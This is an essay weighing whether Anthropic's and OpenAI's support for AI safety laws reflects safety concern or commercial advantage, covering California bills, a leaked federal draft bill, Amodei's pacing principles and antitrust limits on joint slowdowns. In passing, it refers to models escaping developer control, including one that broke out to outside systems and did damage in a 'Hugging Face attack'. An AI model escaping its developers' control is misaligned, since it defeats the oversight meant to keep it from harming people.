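In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with moral motives and people with commercial ones can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists backed the ban because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, so the bootleggers didn't have to supply one.

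The two groups agreed on the law but wanted different enforcement. The Baptists wanted all Sunday sales to stop, while the bootleggers wanted the police to close the shops but leave bootleggers alone. A rule's exemptions, its penalties and who enforces it are therefore evidence of which interest shaped it.

In Yandle's example, the moral and commercial interests belonged to different people, but an AI executive can have both. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that many of the labs' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but he still sees a conflict of interest because the labs spend huge sums, have little protection against cheaper competitors and need investors. He thinks governments should not let them form "a safety cartel". Karpf (2026) makes a similar objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Amodei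 proposed to slow the race while his own company was winning it. Both objections apply even if everyone involved is sincere.

A lab that wanted rules mainly to hold back smaller competitors would favour duties that it already met or that nobody could easily enforce against it, and it would want small firms to have the same duties. Its support would weaken once a rule threatened its revenue or its standing with the government. It would probably ask for weaker rules in private drafts than in public statements. A lab that wanted safety would probably do the opposite in each case, although it might reasonably oppose a badly written bill.

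### Two California bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In July Anthropic said it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop a proposed new agency and stop the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that regulation belonged at the federal level and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Newsom vetoed it in September.

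The bill would have bound both labs and exempted nearly every start-up, so it was a poor way to keep small competitors out. Neither lab was enthusiastic about it. Anthropic's requests also reduced the state's power over Anthropic, which suggests that the lab was weakening rules that would burden itself. Sacks makes a different complaint, that it shapes rules to burden its competitors, and only that would harm start-ups. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei says he was cautious in those years because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so early laws might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. That is plausible, but a company that simply disliked penalties could have given the same reason.

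SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less. Developers of frontier models must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it, and Amodei lists it with similar laws in New York and Illinois that the company supported. Anthropic's support is weak evidence of its motives because it already published most of what the law requires. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August, it had asked Newsom to treat labs as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements.

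Anthropic later wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own scaling policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and another "for real". A company has an honest reason to promise less when breaking a promise brings a fine. Even so, the two documents show that a disclosure law may bind a lab to less than the lab says it does voluntarily.

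In May 2025, Congress was considering a bill to stop states from regulating AI. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied members to vote against it, which angered White House officials at a time when most technology executives were courting them. The bill would have spared Anthropic the cost of complying with state laws. By opposing it, the company supported keeping rules that would bind it and damaged its relations with the government. This is the best evidence in its legislative record that it wanted more than a commercial advantage.

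### The draft bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was privately circulating its own federal AI safety bill among lawmakers, and Anthropic confirmed this the same day. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent danger of a catastrophe. The draft defines a catastrophe as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or severely injured. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

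Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the labs periodically. The labs could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Neither the department nor any other federal agency could suspend a model on its own. The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

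The draft's treatment of small firms contradicts the usual charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic based the draft on a June framework whose rules apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would not affect Cohere unless the company crossed one of those thresholds.

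The draft does much worse on consistency with what Anthropic had said in public.

| Subject | Anthropic's public proposals, June 2026 | Private draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government can block a model | If it finds unacceptable risk in light of an outside assessment | If a judge agrees that a catastrophe is foreseeable and imminent | If the model poses unacceptable risk or lacks safeguards to match its abilities |
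| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed |
| Using new models to build stronger ones | Outside tests of the risk | No waiting period | A wait of about 60 to 90 days |

In June, Amodei compared the regulator he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 without first having to persuade a judge that another crash was imminent. The October draft would have given the Commerce Department much less power.

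Critics noticed the difference within hours, and Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, said the draft did not meet the condition Anthropic set in June for overriding state law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that states would lose the power to suspend a dangerous model, while the federal government would have to meet an "absurdly high bar" to use its own. The department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Eight states were already seeking a court order to stop OpenAI from testing more advanced models without adequate safeguards.

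Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. But he thought it was weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House had introduced that summer. He noted that auditors would not need a government licence, so they might compete to give the labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier draft from the same two members that required licensed auditors and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. That draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, so Anthropic was not alone in wanting to limit the states.

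Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied over the following days. thezvi reproduces his answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legal language, did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and went to a few congressional offices that had asked for a text. He also said that the damage threshold came from California law and that some members of Congress would not pass any bill that left the states unrestricted. He promised to revise the section on state law and said the standard for blocking a model should not be so high that nobody ever used the power.

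Cimino also pointed out that the draft covered a lab's internal use of a model and would require labs to report a model that broke out and reached outside systems. Under those terms, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack, but a judge could not have suspended the model over the damage it did, which was far below $1 billion.

Anthropic had a reason other than profit to distrust officials. The Trump administration had barred it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to shut down its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock accepts that even someone serious about safety might want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. This explains why the draft required a judge, but not why the judge had to find an imminent catastrophe or why the states had to give up powers. A wish to protect Anthropic's business from government orders explains both, though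 Cimino's account of bargaining with Congress could also explain the limits on states.

The duties that laws such as SB 53 place on large developers already leave small firms out, so a national law overriding those duties would mainly benefit companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. A single national law may still help small businesses with AI rules more generally. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the industry lobbyist Matt Schruers argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for them.

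The draft is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic tried to soften rules for itself, but almost no evidence that it tried to exclude start-ups. Earlier versions of the draft and the accompanying messages would show whether Anthropic's policy staff or congressional offices asked for the high standard.

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks later, Amodei's November essay asked for much more. His five principles cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and pacing the frontier. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers at or near the frontier would have to disclose serious incidents and assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release. A government agency, or testers it authorised, would examine the models. Officials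 could then follow a defined procedure to stop a release, internal use or a training run.

In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) thinks this comes close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every AI regulation, which a lab trying to use regulation to protect itself from liability would not ask for.

Some of the five principles would demand little of Anthropic. Mowshowitz observes that the major labs already test their models and have outsiders test them, and he doubts that anyone can write a risk-report requirement that a determined company could not game. Anthropic had also already let evaluators embed in the company. Its support for these measures is weak evidence of sincerity, because they would mostly require competitors to do what Anthropic already does.

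The speed limit would hurt more. By October, Anthropic was finishing models so quickly that a wait of 60 to 90 days for one model would often still be running when the next was ready, and its researchers would usually be working with an older model. Anthropic's voluntary version applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a law written the same way would restrict the leader more than the firms trying to catch up. But Anthropic may not always be the leader. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed first place on a coding index with the last one. A company that fears being overtaken also has reason to want a limit that applies to every company.

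LeCun's worry applies most strongly to the fifth principle, under which officials could stop a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals, so an open-weight developer might never satisfy such a rule, however small or careful it was. The rule could be right on safety grounds and still eliminate the cheapest competition to Anthropic's products. Parekh adds that Amodei suggested in September that a law might limit compute for research, but now prefers ability thresholds because they reward safer models. That choice also suits Anthropic, which has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute.

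Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that incumbents would write even rules aimed only at frontier labs, and would "close the club behind them". Exempting small firms does not fully answer his objection, because a firm would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

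Between October and November, Anthropic moved from having federal law override important state rules to treating it mainly as a minimum. It may have listened to its critics, and Cimino had already said it was working on proposals for pacing. The politics had also changed, since Democrats, who have largely resisted weakening state safeguards, won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The next bill Anthropic gives legislators will be better evidence than the essay, especially if it includes the waiting period and a usable power to stop training.

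### OpenAI's record

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful models. OpenAI said weaker models, including open ones, should not need a licence. The proposal would have bound OpenAI and spared small firms, but it would also have given the few companies already at the frontier a large say in how the licences worked. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI therefore failed the test of whether its private and public positions matched, three years before Anthropic's draft bill leaked.

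OpenAI then moved away from licensing. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had wanted licences as a barrier against competitors, it would have had little reason to drop the idea as open-weight models improved. Its opposition to SB 1047 and its letter on SB 53 fit a simpler motive of not wanting regulators to slow it down.

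Brockman, OpenAI's president, also helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Bores, the sponsor of New York's safety law. He gave the money personally, so the donation is evidence about one executive rather than a company decision. But in November 2026 he and Altman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Parekh points out that the essay specifies no government role, waiting period or enforcement. Without those, OpenAI could support the limits in public while giving up almost nothing.

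The two labs behave alike on China. OpenAI reportedly now supports further restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, which Amodei has long wanted, and both companies have warned policymakers about Chinese open-weight models. These measures bind only the labs' competitors, so they fail the test of whether a rule binds its advocate. Amodei's stated fear that authoritarian states will build AI first at least explains his position. Anthropic has also lost revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers, whereas chip controls cost neither lab any sales.

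OpenAI has opposed binding rules more often than Anthropic has, and has taken fewer positions that hurt its own interests. Both have tried to limit state power over large labs. There is little evidence that either used safety rules to exclude small firms.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Most of the rules above would come from governments, but the labs have also asked for permission to make agreements among themselves, which worries antitrust officials more. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. If two labs agree to delay their next models, customers wait longer and the labs can keep charging the same price for their existing ones. Whatever the labs' reasons, the result looks like a cartel cutting production. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns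 that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

In September Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He asked for a narrow waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. It would help to know what each company requested, since a lab that asked for a narrow waiver in public and a broad one in private would fail the same test as before.

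Officials of both parties were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that nobody needs an exemption because the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request a ruse.

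Kanter's argument is convincing for labs that warn each other about attacks. US agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, but they did not address agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A lab can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but the review often takes months, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In Gan's race model, one lab's restraint achieves far less than a rule that binds all of them, so a lab that cared only about safety would have good reason to want a legal way for labs to slow down together.

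In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would let companies share information about serious AI dangers, including weapons, loss of control and distillation by hostile states. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI. Before a joint delay, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the danger and the planned restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the danger. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

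Two details of the bill would make abuse easier. First, it explicitly forbids companies from using the information-sharing clause to fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts, but does not repeat this for the clause on joint delays. Leading labs might therefore agree to limit smaller developers' use of a model and defend this as a security measure, though they would still have to prove their purpose. Second, the bill exempts the notices from public disclosure, so a start-up might never learn that its suppliers had made such an agreement.

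Because the bill requires an exclusive purpose, a court would also have to judge a lab's motives. The bill allows other purposes only an insubstantial part in the agreement, and few of these companies' decisions have met that standard. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A plaintiff could quote that as evidence of a second purpose. Anthropic could answer that keeping its advantage was only an effect of the agreement, and the judge would probably want to see the company's internal documents before deciding.
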